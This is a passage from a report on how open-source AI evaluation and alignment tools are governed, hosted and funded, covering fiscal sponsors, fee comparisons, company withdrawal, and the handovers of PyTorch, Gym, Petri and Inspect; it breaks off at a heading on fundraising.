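Eric Raymond claimed that projects lose contributors with every extra requirement they impose. Meetings also take time away from maintenance. If the library's six voters met for an hour each month, they would spend 72 hours a year, or about a week and a half of its maintenance time. That is manageable for the library, but two volunteers who each have five hours a week would lose a fifth of their time to a weekly one-hour meeting. *The emergence of governance norms in volunteer-driven open source communities* points out that formal structures are also harder to change than informal ones, because changing them usually takes a large majority and a deliberate review. Sharma and colleagues warn that a core representative group can concentrate power and divide members.

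However, many useful rules take almost no time. GitHub can block a merge until a second person has approved the change. Programmers whom Schweik and English interviewed often didn't realise their project had rules, because the software enforced them. When rules are unwritten, newcomers have to guess who decides what. Raymond was describing volunteers, and *Internet Success* leaves open whether the same applies to people whose employers pay them to contribute.

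A harder objection is that success may lead to more governance, because a project that attracts more people has more to coordinate. It would then develop more rules even if they did nothing for its survival. Both the SourceForge and the Apache results fit this explanation. A good mentor could also lead a project to discuss rules more and separately improve the project. Chakraborti and colleagues cite research by Atkisson that found a significant correlation between who mentored an Apache project and its chances of graduating.

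Growing projects may need formal rules to survive their growth, even if the growth came first. Debian, a volunteer-run version of Linux, made major changes to its rules when it had to settle who would succeed its leader. But this is one case, and none of these studies assigned rules to projects at random. A project should add a rule to solve a specific problem, and should not expect to succeed by copying a successful project's rules.

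### The smallest set for two maintainers

On this evidence, a project with two maintainers needs about four rules, which fit in a short file in its repository:

- State what the tool is for and which requests the project will turn down.
- Give both maintainers the right to merge changes and publish releases, and access to every account.
- Give one of them the final say, or give each the final say over a named part of the code.
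- If one is silent for 60 days, the other may appoint a temporary replacement. If both are silent, a person they have named in advance may do so.

The SourceForge study supports having a clear purpose, which was among the most consistent differences between successful and abandoned projects. Shared access and a named successor should prevent the access problems that Avelino and colleagues' respondents described. Naming the successor in advance also makes it harder for a stranger to gain control by complaining about delays, a tactic that may have helped the attacker in the xz case. No statistical evidence supports giving one person the final say, but two people can't settle a disagreement by voting, and having a single leader did not distinguish abandoned projects from successful ones.

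A tool that runs alongside unreleased models should also require both maintainers to approve each release, even though one person's holiday would then delay releases. The maintainers can put off rules on votes, reserved hours and sanctions until people from a third organisation can merge changes.

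## Choosing a foundation or fiscal sponsor

Banks, employers and courts deal only with people and registered organisations, so a project with no legal form cannot hold money, sign a contract, employ anyone or own its name. One of its members has to do these things personally. If a funder pays her $100,000 for the project, the tax office may treat it as her income. She owes the bill for any servers she rents, and if she registers the project's name as her trademark, it is still hers after she leaves. A contract with a fiscal sponsor solves the problem, but the project cannot sign this contract itself. In the template *Fiscal Sponsorship Agreement* from Software Freedom Conservancy, a New York charity that hosts software projects, named contributors sign on the project's behalf.

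### Four routes to a legal home

- A fiscal sponsor is a registered organisation that receives and spends money for a project that has no legal form of its own.
- A software foundation is a nonprofit that holds a project's name, money or legal rights and gives it a governance structure. Some foundations are also fiscal sponsors.
- The maintainers can set up a new nonprofit, which needs its own board, accounts and annual filings.
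- A university or an existing charity can run the project as part of its own work, as Arcadia Impact did with Inspect Evals. Some groups have several hosts. The EvalEval Coalition, which built a data standard for comparing evaluation results, has three: Hugging Face, the University of Edinburgh and the research group EleutherAI. It received $63,000, according to Founders Pledge's *Our Frontier AI Grantmaking in the First Half of 2026* (2026). A group like this still has to settle which host signs for a grant.

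Fiscal sponsorship has two common forms. In comprehensive sponsorship, or Model A, the project becomes a programme of the sponsor, according to NNFS's *Models of Fiscal Sponsorship*. Nonprofit Law Blog's *Fiscal Sponsorship* adds that the project's money, debts, contracts and staff legally belong to the sponsor. In a pre-approved grant relationship, or Model C, the sponsor receives the donation and passes it on as a grant to a separate person or organisation. That recipient owns the project, according to Nonprofit Quarterly. A maintainer who wants to keep ownership would prefer Model C, but she then signs the contracts and carries the risk herself. In the *2023 Fiscal Sponsor Field Scan*, 72% of the sponsors surveyed offered Model A, 68% offered Model C and 48% offered both.

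Sponsors also differ in how closely they supervise spending. Northeastern University School of Law's *Fiscal Sponsorships* (2025) advises projects to find this out before they sign, since some sponsors restrict how a project may use its money and others leave daily decisions to the project.

### Five hosts and their terms

American tax law distinguishes charities, under section 501(c)(3), from business associations, under section 501(c)(6). Private foundations can give to charities with little extra paperwork, but they must supervise grants to business associations more closely, and some will not make such grants. A maintainer should therefore ask her funder which kind of host it can pay before choosing one.

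**NumFOCUS** is a charity that supports scientific software, including the Python libraries NumPy and pandas. Its sponsored projects apply for grants with NumFOCUS as the official grantee, so it signs the agreement and answers to the funder. It occasionally does this for other projects, deciding case by case. Each project's leaders decide what to build and how to spend the money, which can include paying developers. NumFOCUS is a natural candidate for an interpretability library because its staff already handle research grants for similar software.

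**Software Freedom Conservancy** is also a charity, and projects that join it formally become part of it, much like departments. The Conservancy says this gives project leaders some protection from personal liability. It will also run a project's leadership elections, and a project can use its funds to pay developers. The usual fee is 10% of a project's income, but the Conservancy sometimes negotiates a higher fee with projects that mainly run events, because events take the most staff time.

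**Open Source Collective** is a business association that has hosted projects since 2017. It issues invoices, manages the bank account, and reviews and signs contracts. Simply Secure reports that Open Source Collective hosts over 3,000 projects for a 10% fee, and that joining a sponsor is generally far simpler than setting up an organisation. A project's administrators approve its expenses, and developers usually get paid by submitting invoices as contractors.

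**The Apache Software Foundation** is a charity that charges projects no fee, provides servers and legal support, and holds the trademark on the project's name. A committee of each project's own developers makes its technical decisions, and Apache's individual members elect the foundation's board. New projects must normally go through the Apache Incubator, adopt Apache's licence and follow its voting procedures. Apache does not pay people to develop its projects, and most of the paid developers work for companies that use the software. It is therefore a poor choice for a maintainer who needs funding for her salary.

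**The Linux Foundation** is a business association that hosts many separate funds, each paid for by member companies. Typically, members' representatives on a governing board set the budget, while a technical committee makes decisions about the code. The board can choose to pay developers. One of these funds, the GraphQL Foundation (2022), requires members to pay the first full year's fee within 30 days of the invoice. Neither it nor KernelCI (2018), a fund for testing the Linux kernel, gives refunds to members that resign. This makes income predictable for a year, but members can decline to renew.

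### What reaches the work from $100,000

The table shows how much of a $100,000 grant each arrangement would leave for the project. The usual rates for the two forms of sponsorship come from Northeastern University School of Law. The rate for the Linux Foundation fund is the one in many of its charters, 9% of the first million dollars a year and 6% of the rest. The rate for the university arrangement is an assumption.

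| Arrangement | Charge | Left for the project |
|---|---|---|
| Comprehensive sponsor, usual rates | 10–15% | $85,000–$90,000 |
| Pre-approved grant sponsor, usual rates | 4–9% | $91,000–$96,000 |
| Software Freedom Conservancy | 10% | $90,000 |
| Open Source Collective | 10%, plus 1–5% for payment processing | $85,000–$89,000 |
| Linux Foundation fund | 9% | $91,000 |
| Linux Foundation crowdfunding | None for now | $100,000 |
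| University that adds 50% to direct costs | One-third of the total | $66,667 |

The processing costs for Open Source Collective are those reported by PHP, a programming-language project that uses it, and they depend on how the donor pays. A project joining NumFOCUS can budget using the rate in the first row until NumFOCUS confirms its rate. According to the Linux Foundation's *Raise funds for your open source project*, its crowdfunding service is free because the foundation covers the costs until the service has raised $10 million. The service is a good place to collect donations, but a project can't count on it staying free for years.

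A university's overhead rate often applies to direct costs (the money spent on the work itself) rather than to the whole grant, so a 50% rate takes a third of the total and a 15% rate takes about 13%. Universities often accept a lower rate from private funders than from governments, so it is worth asking for one.

Tax can cost more than a sponsor's fee, as Arcadia Impact found with its UK AISI contract. A contract that pays $100,000 including 20% value-added tax leaves only $83,333 before any fee. A grant that buys no service often avoids the tax, so it helps to settle the form of payment early. Hosts can also add money. Arcadia Impact reports that in many cases it paid contractors from its own budget to maintain the management and quality of the work on Inspect Evals.

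If a full-time maintainer costs $150,000 a year, $100,000 would pay for eight months of her work, and the $90,000 left after the sponsor's fee would pay for a little over seven. The $10,000 fee equals about 17 working days of her pay. The fee is worth paying if she would otherwise spend longer than that on accounts, contracts and tax forms, or if the funder could not pay her without a sponsor.

A new nonprofit avoids the sponsor's fee but has to pay for its own accounting, insurance, filings and legal advice. If these cost $25,000 a year, it saves money compared with a 10% sponsor only once it raises more than $250,000 a year, and somebody still has to manage it. Below that level, the main reason to set one up is control.

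### Does joining a foundation help a project survive?

Projects that belong to foundations may last longer because foundations choose strong projects. Suppose 200 projects apply to a foundation. Half are strong, with a 90% chance of lasting five years, and half are weak, with a 40% chance. The foundation admits 60 strong projects and 10 weak ones but gives them no help. Five years later, we would expect 58 of its 70 projects to be active (83%), compared with 72 of the 130 it left out (55%), a difference due entirely to selection.

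Apache's effect on projects is especially hard to separate from its selection of them. Its graduation rules require developers from several organisations, so all its graduates have them. The Incubator studies can't isolate the effect of joining Apache either, because the retired projects they compare with graduates had also joined.

A better study would compare projects that a foundation narrowly accepted with those it narrowly rejected, or follow projects before and after they joined alongside similar projects that stayed out. Daniel Yue and Frank Nagle studied PyTorch before and after its move from Meta to the Linux Foundation in 2022. Meta then contributed less, while chip makers, whose products need to work well with PyTorch, contributed more. Contributions from companies that built applications with PyTorch did not noticeably change.

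This is better evidence of an effect than a comparison of members with non-members. It suggests that a neutral foundation can attract companies that were reluctant to strengthen a competitor's project, though the former owner may contribute less. But PyTorch was already one of the most widely used tools in machine learning, and many companies had staff who could contribute to it. A small alignment library may have no such companies to attract.

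The evidence therefore gives little reason to expect that a small tool will gain new maintainers by joining a foundation. The practical services are a better reason to join, since a project that can't accept a grant or sign a contract needs a host whether or not membership improves its chances.

### When the host itself fails

Open Collective Foundation, a charity that hosted more than 600 groups, announced on 28 February 2024 that it would dissolve at the end of the year. It said it could not sustain both its complex services and the fees it paid for the Open Collective fundraising platform. Open Source Collective, a separate organisation, stayed open. Both grew out of the company that ran the platform. *The buyout*, a talk at FOSDEM 2026, recounts how that company raised about $2.8 million in venture capital and then created host organisations.

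Its groups could accept donations only until 15 March, about two weeks after the announcement. They had until 30 September to spend their money or move it to another sponsor or a new nonprofit of their own. Donors had given the money for charitable purposes, so it generally had to go to another charity or stay in charitable use. Open Source Collective was therefore not a simple substitute, even though it used the same platform. Groups with employees also had to find them a new employer, and groups with regular donors had to ask those donors to give through the new host.

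This closure was orderly, and groups had seven months to move their money. An insolvent sponsor could do more damage. In comprehensive sponsorship, the sponsor legally owns the project's bank balance. If the sponsor has already spent that money on its own bills, the project may not get it back, even if the donor restricted how it could be used.

Low fees may add to this risk. Software Freedom Conservancy says its 10% fee generally doesn't cover all the work it does for a project, so it needs other donations to cover the rest. A project considering the cheapest host should ask what other income pays the host's staff.

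NumFOCUS is the official grantee for its sponsored projects, so it handles their money as well as its own, and its total income and assets can make it look richer than it is. Net assets without donor restrictions, listed in its annual accounts, are a better guide because they are the money it can spend on itself. Suppose a host reports net assets of $10 million, of which $9.4 million is restricted to its projects, and running the organisation costs $2.4 million a year. Its own reserves of $600,000 would last three months if its income stopped. If its projects raise $10 million a year and it keeps 10%, fees cover less than half of its running costs, and it needs events, sponsors or donations for the rest. A project should make this calculation with the latest NumFOCUS accounts before it signs, and repeat it every year, because one year's surplus may come from a single large grant.

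Some precautions take little effort. The agreement should let the project leave with its money, name and online accounts, and should require the host to give notice before it closes. The project should ask for a quarterly statement of its balance. It can also ask a funder to pay each year's money separately, so that one host doesn't hold several years' income at once.

### Meridian Labs and Generality Labs

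New nonprofits now maintain several of the main evaluation tools. Meridian Labs develops Inspect with UK AISI, and Inspect's creator, JJ Allaire, is a founder there (UK AI Security Institute, *Releasing AISI’s Engineering Playbook*). The two organisations also worked closely to build Inspect Scout, a tool for analysing evaluation transcripts. Meridian Labs took over Petri as well in May 2026, as Mitchell (2026) reported in *Anthropic hands Petri AI test tool to Meridian Labs*. Generality Labs, which succeeded Arcadia Impact as maintainer of Inspect Evals, is a London-based nonprofit that builds tools for evaluating the risks of advanced AI and the measures meant to reduce them.

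Meridian Labs and Generality Labs do much of the development or maintenance themselves, whereas Apache provides a structure in which other people's employees write the code. Their approach suits tools that need expert attention every week, but users then depend on one small organisation as both the tool's legal host and its developer or maintainer. If Meridian Labs ran out of money, Inspect, Scout and Petri could lose their host and developers at the same time, though UK AISI might keep Inspect going. Maintainers of a project hosted by Open Source Collective could carry on with a new host if it closed.

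Anthropic compared the transfer of Petri with its earlier donation of the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting AI models to other software, to the Linux Foundation. In both cases, Anthropic gave control to a nonprofit. But the Linux Foundation has published charters and membership terms for many of its funds, so outsiders can see how companies obtain votes and what they pay. Anthropic's announcement describes Meridian Labs, which received Petri, as an "AI evaluation nonprofit" but doesn't state its legal form, funders or board members. The Inspect Evals package description is similarly brief about Generality Labs.

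A London nonprofit could be a registered charity, a community interest company or an ordinary company limited by guarantee, so knowing that an organisation is a nonprofit does not settle these questions. Companies House, the British company register, publishes companies' accounts and the names of their directors. The Charity Commission does the same for charities and their trustees. For American organisations, the main source is Form 990, an annual tax return that lists board members, income and spending. ProPublica explains in *Model Evaluation And Threat Research*, its page on the AI evaluation nonprofit METR, that a tax-exempt organisation must normally file the full form unless it has less than $200,000 in revenue and less than $500,000 in assets. Those with revenue under $50,000 need only confirm that they still exist.

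These records have gaps that matter for a young organisation. A return covers a year that has already ended, and a charity's public version usually omits donors' names. Users who want to know whether an AI company funds a supposedly neutral test will probably have to ask the nonprofit or search funders' lists of grants.

FAR.AI, an AI safety research organisation, publishes more than the minimum. Its page *We are committed to transparency* has its application for tax-exempt status and its Form 990 for each year from 2022 to 2024. According to the same page, FAR.AI was a fiscally sponsored project of Players Philanthropy Fund for most of 2022, before it incorporated that October. Maintainers who eventually want their own nonprofit can also start with a sponsor and incorporate once they have a steady income.

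Meridian Labs and Generality Labs could each answer most questions about their independence with one web page listing their legal form, board members, funders above a stated amount, and the owner of each tool's name. A laboratory thinking of relying on their tools should ask for this information and ask what would happen to the tools if the organisation closed.

### Which to choose

**One maintainer with a grant** should usually join a fiscal sponsor. If a private foundation is paying, it will find a charity such as NumFOCUS or Software Freedom Conservancy easiest to fund. If the money comes mostly from companies or small donors, Open Source Collective is a good fit because it is less involved in the project and makes invoices simple to submit. She should contact the sponsor before applying for the grant, because the sponsor may have to be the applicant. For a single grant of $10,000 or $20,000,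 she should first ask whether the funder can pay her directly, since a few invoices may be less trouble than a new legal relationship.

**A tool used by competing laboratories** needs a host that none of them controls. A Linux Foundation fund works if several companies will commit to paying yearly fees and sending people to board meetings. A tool that needs two engineers but lacks that commitment would do better at a specialised nonprofit that employs the engineers. The laboratories should then insist that no single company provides most of the nonprofit's budget or appoints most of its board, and the nonprofit should own the tool's name and control its releases.

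**A dataset with legal risk**, such as one containing copyrighted text or private conversations, needs legal advice before any fundraising. A comprehensive sponsor would take on the liability, so it may refuse the dataset or demand changes. It may also have licensing requirements. For learning and event programmes, Software Freedom Conservancy asks for Creative Commons licences that let others share the material, which would be hard to offer for data that the project doesn't fully own. A university with its own lawyers and an ethics board is often a better host. If no host will take the dataset, a separate nonprofit would protect other projects' money from a lawsuit, but it would not make an unlawful dataset lawful. The maintainers should find out why each host refused before they set up a nonprofit.

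## Depending on a company or government sponsor

The UK government built Inspect, Anthropic built Petri, and Meta built PyTorch. Each needed the tool for its own work, paid people to maintain it, and let everyone else use it. Such a sponsor can put far more labour into a tool than most donors could pay for, but users usually have no contract that obliges the sponsor to keep maintaining it.

### What a sponsor provides and controls

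A sponsor pays salaries, so maintainers can work on the tool during the day instead of after another job. It also pays for computing. Anthropic's first published tests with Petri produced 38,850 sets of scores, whereas volunteers at Inspect Evals usually tested only part of the data.

An employer also tests the tool by using it. *Igniting Innovation* (Yue and Nagle, 2025) reports that Meta takes the PyTorch code for its own products directly from the latest public version, so its engineers have good reason to find new faults quickly. But the same arrangement gave Meta control. The public code mirrored Meta's internal copy, and only current Meta employees could merge changes.

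A sponsor typically controls the following:

- Priorities. Employees work on what their employer needs, and other users' requests wait.
- The licence. A sponsor that owns the copyright can release future versions on stricter terms, although earlier versions keep their old licence. HashiCorp did this in August 2023 with Terraform, a program for setting up servers, and some of its users responded with a fork called OpenTofu.
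- The name. An open licence for code normally gives nobody else a right to the trademark, so a fork needs a new name that users have to discover.
- Release rights. If the employer owns the account that publishes new versions, an engineer who leaves can still write a fix but can't send it to users under the old name.

Yue and Nagle distinguish access rights (who may use the technology now) from control rights (who decides its future). An open licence secures access but leaves control with the sponsor.

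### How often companies leave

The best evidence on companies withdrawing comes from OpenStack, free software for running cloud computing services. Zhang, He and Zhou (2022), in *Commercial Participation in OpenStack*, counted 490 companies that took part in its first 18 versions, up to August 2018. Company employees made about 90% of the changes. More than half of the companies that joined in a given version later withdrew.

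*Turnover of Companies in OpenStack* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2022) found that about 12% of the companies active in one version had left by the next. OpenStack publishes a version every six months, so more than half would have left within three years if every company had faced the same risk, but companies that contributed more were more likely to stay. Developers most often said a company withdrew because it had achieved its commercial goal or had failed to, and better software would not have kept it in either case. One former participant, for example, had given up on building a public cloud.

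OpenStack could lose many minor contributors without much harm, but about 70% of its projects relied mainly on one company. Rackspace, a cloud provider, launched one of these, a networking project called quark, in OpenStack's seventh version and withdrew in the 15th, about four years later. Quark has been inactive since.

Projects with a dominant company also attracted fewer other companies and volunteers. When Zhang and colleagues surveyed 34 developers, 18 associated domination with lower participation by other companies, and one wrote that smaller participants worried about being "free labor to the main sponsor." But some projects have a single contributor because nobody else needs them. For example, the storage company Linbit was the only contributor to a plug-in for its own product.

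The researchers suggest that a community should investigate once one company makes more than half of a project's changes. This is a rule of thumb, and PyTorch has been above that threshold for most of its history without failing. A company's share of changes shows how much a project depends on its sponsor, but not whether the sponsor is about to leave.

*Anchor Sponsor Firms in Open Source Software Ecosystems* (2025) points out that a company may leave more suddenly than an individual would. One budget decision can remove a whole team on the same day. If a project's five expert maintainers all work at one laboratory, its truck factor looks safe, but the laboratory could end all five people's work at once. Anyone assessing such a tool should therefore also calculate the truck factor by counting employers instead of people.

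### What changed when Meta gave up control of PyTorch

Meta moved PyTorch to the Linux Foundation in September 2022. The project's first governing board had representatives from AMD, Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, Meta, Microsoft Azure and Nvidia, according to Meta's *Announcing the PyTorch Foundation to Accelerate Progress in AI Research* (2022). The move changed who controlled the project but didn't affect access to the code, which PyTorch's licence already let anyone use.

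Yue and Nagle expected the change to matter most to chip makers because of what economists call the hold-up problem. If a chip maker spent a year making PyTorch run well on its processors and Meta then dropped support for them, most of that work would be worthless. Fear of this can stop the chip maker from starting. A company that builds an application with PyTorch has less to fear, since it relies on standard functions that Meta is unlikely to remove.

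They tested this on 4,138 people who changed PyTorch's code between April 2020 and September 2023. The table, calculated from their regression results, gives the share of each group who contributed in an average month. The middle period is when Meta had agreed to the move in principle and was recruiting a few other companies.

| Employer | Before April 2022 | April to September 2022 | From October 2022 |
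|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | 12% | 16% | 12% |
| Chip makers | 10% | 18% | 20% |
| Other companies | 12% | 12% | 11% |

Chip makers' participation doubled, as the theory predicts, while participation by other outside companies barely changed. Meta's participation rose before the announcement and then fell back to roughly its earlier level. Yue and Nagle found a statistically clear fall below that level only when they left out the first months of their data. They don't claim that the move caused this fall, because Meta chose the timing and may already have planned to invest less. The net gain for PyTorch was very small.

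ChatGPT's release in late 2022 could have increased chip makers' participation by making everyone more interested in AI. To test this, the researchers looked at TensorFlow, Google's competing framework, which had no change of control. Chip makers' participation fell there, at about the same rate as other companies', which makes the hold-up explanation more convincing. Nagle's laboratory receives money from the Linux Foundation, which had no role in the analysis.

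Formal control of PyTorch moved faster than daily control. As of July 2024, nearly two years after the move was announced, only Meta employees could merge changes. The PyTorch Foundation also acknowledges that it could not sustain its automated testing without engineers and hardware from Meta, Nvidia and other members.

The organisations most like chip makers are those that build something that works only with one alignment tool. METR, for example, has built its evaluation platform on Inspect. It would lose more than an ordinary user if Inspect changed direction, so it has more reason to want a say in how Inspect develops.

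### Gym and Vivaria

OpenAI released Gym in April 2016. It gave researchers a standard way to connect a learning program to a simulated environment, such as a video game. The program chooses an action, and the environment returns the result and a reward. Gym became the usual interface for reinforcement learning research, but OpenAI gradually stopped maintaining it, probably because its own research had moved towards language models.

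In 2021 a group of outside developers led by Jordan Terry took over maintenance of Gym with OpenAI's agreement. In October 2022 they announced the Farama Foundation, a nonprofit for reinforcement learning tools, and moved their work to a fork called Gymnasium. OpenAI's package stopped receiving updates. The licence let the maintainers take the code, which they already knew, but they did not keep the well-known name, so users had to install a different package and change their imports. Many also had to adapt to a new format for the values the environment returns.

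OpenAI also stopped updating Safety Gym, a set of environments it published in 2019 for research on avoiding dangerous actions. Researchers at Peking University later built a successor, Safety-Gymnasium. In both cases people outside the company continued the work, but users had no assurance that anyone would when they adopted the original.

METR retired its tool, Vivaria, in a more orderly way. It had built Vivaria to run its own evaluations and published the code in 2024, when Inspect was also new. It later advised people to use Inspect for new work, and by January 2026 it had moved its main measurements to Inspect. The UK AI Security Institute quotes METR's Mischa Spiegelmock, who calls Inspect "absolutely central" to METR's evaluations and says METR contributes to the code.

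METR gave up control in exchange for a tool that other organisations help to maintain, and it came to depend on a foreign government's project. Changing frameworks can also alter a model's score, so researchers need to run the old and new systems side by side for a while before comparing results across the change.

### What Anthropic handed over with Petri

Anthropic handed Petri to Meridian Labs in May 2026, seven months after first releasing it. Anthropic said the move would keep Petri independent of any AI laboratory, so that people across the industry would see its results as neutral and credible.

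The concern was reasonable, because Anthropic had written the scenarios and scoring rules and its own model scored well. In the tests it published with the first version, Claude Sonnet 4.5 roughly tied with OpenAI's GPT-5 for the best overall safety results. Anthropic used judge models from three companies to limit bias, but still found slight evidence that some of them favoured their own family of models. This does not show that the results were wrong, but a competitor with a poor score could easily have objected to them.

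A handover can move the code, the name, the staff and the money, and each matters separately:

- Code. Anthropic has disclosed that Meridian Labs now develops Petri. Meridian Labs' *Inspect Petri* describes the current version as a collaboration with a team at UK AISI, based on Anthropic's original work.
- Name. Meridian Labs uses the Petri name, but Anthropic's announcement doesn't state whether it transferred the rights or only gave permission.
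- Staff. Anthropic did not announce whether any of its engineers would move or keep contributing.
- Money. Nor did it announce any payment to Meridian Labs for the extra work.

Anthropic has therefore clearly disclosed only one of the four. The omissions may be harmless, and money from Anthropic would not necessarily make Petri less neutral. Users might be better off if Meridian Labs had a grant from Anthropic than if it had no transition money. But they need to know the size of any grant and how long it lasts to judge whether Meridian Labs could afford to disagree with Anthropic.

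The transfer also doesn't change Anthropic's earlier choices. Petri now includes over 170 scenarios, and Anthropic probably wrote most of them, since it had published 181 by January 2026. Another group could test Petri's neutrality directly by writing its own scenarios, using different judges and checking whether the models rank in roughly the same order.

Anthropic has a good reason to keep helping with Petri, since it uses the tool to assess its own models. That makes Petri's position better than Gym's, as long as Anthropic contributes its fixes to the public version instead of a private fork.

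### Inspect and the British government

UK AISI published Inspect in May 2024. Interoperable Europe's *Inspect, the UK government backed open source AI testing platform* (2024) describes the institute as part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. It also reports that Inspect has an MIT licence, which lets anyone copy, change and redistribute the code. The British government therefore can't take existing versions away from users.

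A government institute has an advantage over an AI company as Inspect's sponsor, because it sells no models that the tool could be biased towards. Its weakness is that ministers can change its budget and purpose, and governments can reorganise quickly. The institute changed its name from AI Safety Institute to AI Security Institute in February 2025. Its original GitHub account had a harmless but outdated name, that of the Department for Business, Energy and Industrial Strategy, which the government had abolished in 2023, before the institute existed.

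Some of the expertise is already outside government, since Inspect's creator is now at Meridian Labs. According to a list UK AISI published in early 2026, Meridian Labs maintained the Inspect extensions for analysing transcripts, drawing charts and running many evaluations at once. UK AISI maintained several sandboxes, which isolate a model while it runs untrusted code, and extensions for cybersecurity tests and for experiments on monitoring AI systems.

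The effect of a budget cut would depend on where it fell:

- Sandboxes would be the most urgent problem. An unrepaired fault could let a model reach other machines during a test, so a lapse would be dangerous as well as inconvenient.
- Outside contracts are easy to cut. The one for Inspect Evals had already shrunk by the autumn of 2025.
- Petri would lose the UK AISI team that works on it with Meridian Labs.
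- Inspect's core would probably continue, because Meridian Labs employs people who know it and organisations such as METR depend on it. New features would arrive more slowly.

How well Inspect could withstand the loss of UK AISI funding depends on who pays Meridian Labs. Suppose UK AISI and Meridian Labs each employ three engineers to work on Inspect. If Meridian Labs raises its own money, losing all UK AISI funding would leave three engineers. If UK AISI also pays for half of Meridian Labs' work, there would be money for only one and a half. UK AISI's announcements name Meridian Labs as a partner but don't give the division of staff or money, so an organisation that relies on Inspect should ask for those figures.

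Outside contributors add some protection, though their funding can be precarious. *Manifund's 1 month full time contributing software to Inspect* describes an engineer whose work Meridian Labs built two of its packages on. The engineer had money for one month and asked for another $10,000 to cover the next. A sponsor that wants capable successors could start by paying such contributors for a year at a time.

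### A new owner at Hugging Face

On 3 September 2026 Nvidia confirmed that it had agreed to buy Hugging Face for $12.93 billion. Taha (2026), in *Nvidia to buy Hugging Face in $12.93 billion deal*, reports that Hugging Face has more than 18 million users. It hosts models and datasets and publishes some of the most widely used libraries for working with them. Many evaluations, including some in Inspect Evals, download their questions from it.

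Estrada (2026) calculates that Nvidia agreed to pay about 86 times Hugging Face's annual revenue of roughly $150 million, and concludes that Nvidia values the company mainly for its position in open-source AI. This gives Nvidia a reason to keep users satisfied, since the hub would be worth much less if researchers abandoned it, but also a reason to steer users towards its own products.

Nvidia has promised that developers won't have to use its hardware. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, wrote that Hugging Face "will remain an open platform for the entire AI ecosystem," as quoted in Semafor's *Nvidia to buy Hugging Face for nearly $13 billion* (2026). These promises are useful, but they would still allow Hugging Face to charge for storage, limit downloads or delete old files.

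Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face reverses what happened to PyTorch. Yue and Nagle cite Hugging Face as an example of a company that others may trust with control because of its reputation. Nvidia's competitors AMD, Intel and Qualcomm had all invested in Hugging Face, according to SiliconANGLE's *Nvidia confirms $12.9B acquisition of AI hosting platform Hugging Face* (2026). If the hold-up theory is right, those companies will be more cautious about adapting their products to Hugging Face's libraries. Researchers could check this in a year or two by counting contributions from each chip maker, as Yue and Nagle did.

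There is little evidence on how often such purchases harm users. *Individual context-free online community health indicators fail to identify open source software* (2023) lists acquisition among nine reasons why open-source projects fail, but the list doesn't show how many acquired projects survived. This evidence doesn't require alignment researchers to leave Hugging Face, but they should copy any data they couldn't replace, which would have been sensible under the old owner too.

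### Company tools and community tools

Company-backed tools are often better staffed. Meta's employees made about 71% of all changes to PyTorch up to 2024, and Anthropic published a second version of Petri within four months of the first. TransformerLens, which depended on part-time maintainers and small grants, lagged for years in supporting new models. Users who need a tool to work with newly released models may reasonably prefer one with a salaried team.

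Community tools are easier to continue because outsiders already have the necessary rights and know how to use them. When a TransformerLens maintainer steps back, the next one can keep the same name, package and issue list. Gym's outside maintainers had most of the knowledge they needed but still had to move users to a new package. A company's tool may also rely on internal test machines or unpublished code that successors can't obtain.

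These cases can't show whether sponsored or community-run tools last longer. Famous tools are more likely to find someone to take them over, and few people write about a community project that stopped when its only maintainer found a new job. The two kinds also overlap. PyTorch has a foundation but still depends on companies' staff, and Gymnasium began as a company's tool.

Prospective users can ask whether the sponsor needs the tool for its own work. UK AISI runs many of its evaluations on Inspect, so neglecting it would hurt the institute as well as other users. A company that publishes a benchmark with a paper may have no further use for it once the paper is out. A sponsor can also stop needing a tool later, as OpenAI probably did with Gym, so even a committed sponsor should plan for the possibility of leaving.

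### Preparing for a sponsor's exit

The preparations below start with those that are hardest to arrange after a sponsor has lost interest.

1. Choose an open licence and keep a record of who owns the copyright. Without a suitable licence, successors may have no right to continue. The licence should also cover the data, the documentation and the scripts that build a release.

2. Appoint at least one maintainer whom the sponsor doesn't employ, with the right to merge changes and publish releases. This takes longest, because she has to learn the code and earn the team's trust. She should publish a routine release while the sponsor's engineers are still there to help, since this will reveal any step that needs an internal password.

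3. Make the name transferable. The sponsor can promise in writing to give the trademark, package name and web address to an agreed successor, such as a nonprofit, if it stops maintaining the tool. Users then keep receiving updates without having to find a fork.

4. Mirror the data with a host that has a different owner. A copy of a GitHub repository includes the code and its history but not the public list of issues, so someone has to export that separately. Datasets need a permanent copy as well, with a record of the exact version that each evaluation uses.

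5. Agree on a notice period. Six months would let users finish current projects and give the maintainers time to look for a new employer or host. It may not be enough to find a successor: among the abandoned projects that recovered in Avelino and colleagues' study, more than a third waited over a year for a new key developer.

6. Set aside transition money. If the sponsor's engineers keep working during the six months' notice, the fund could then pay one maintainer for another six. At $150,000 a year that is $75,000, or about $83,300 if a fiscal sponsor keeps 10%.

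Users have the most influence before they adopt a tool. A laboratory about to move its evaluations to a new framework can ask for these commitments as a condition, and several laboratories asking together would be harder to refuse. The first four require little from a sponsor beyond staff time. If the sponsor won't promise notice or transition money, the laboratory can still adopt the tool, but it should keep one engineer familiar enough with the code to maintain a fork.

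## Raising money from users

Maintainers of a tool that has no sponsor, or is about to lose one, can ask its users for money. Users can donate, or they can pay for something extra, such as faster answers to their questions. Donations are easy to set up and a few maintainers live on them, but most projects that try them receive very little.

### Four ways to give

GitHub Sponsors lets anyone with a GitHub account pay a developer or a project, once or every month. Recipients may offer rewards, such as priority for a donor's bug reports. When the programme began, GitHub charged no platform fee and matched up to $5,000 of a developer's sponsorship income in the first year (GitHub, 2019). The matching offer closed to new applicants in January 2020. *Incentivizing Innovation in Open Source* (Conti, Gupta and colleagues, 2023) reported that personal accounts still paid no fee in 2023 and organisations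 paid 10%.

Open Collective raises money for a project and publishes every payment in and out. Donors choose the project, and its administrators decide how to spend the money. The project also needs a host to hold its funds, such as Open Source Collective, which charges a 10% fee.

thanks.dev suits companies that don't want to pick recipients themselves. It scans a company's code for dependencies, divides a budget among their maintainers and makes the payments. Maintainers have to accept the money, so someone who never answers gets nothing. A company should check what thanks.dev currently charges before it signs up.

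Companies that join the Open Source Pledge, which the software company Sentry started in 2024, promise to pay maintainers at least $2,000 a year for each full-time developer they employ. The Pledge doesn't handle the money, so each company chooses whom to pay and how. According to Sentry's *We just gave a million dollars to Open Source maintainers*, the company gave $495,000 of its 2026 budget through thanks.dev, $305,000 to foundations, $100,000 through Ecosyste.ms and $100,000 to projects that one of its teams picked. NumFOCUS, the foundation closest to alignment tools, received $10,000.

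### How much money there is

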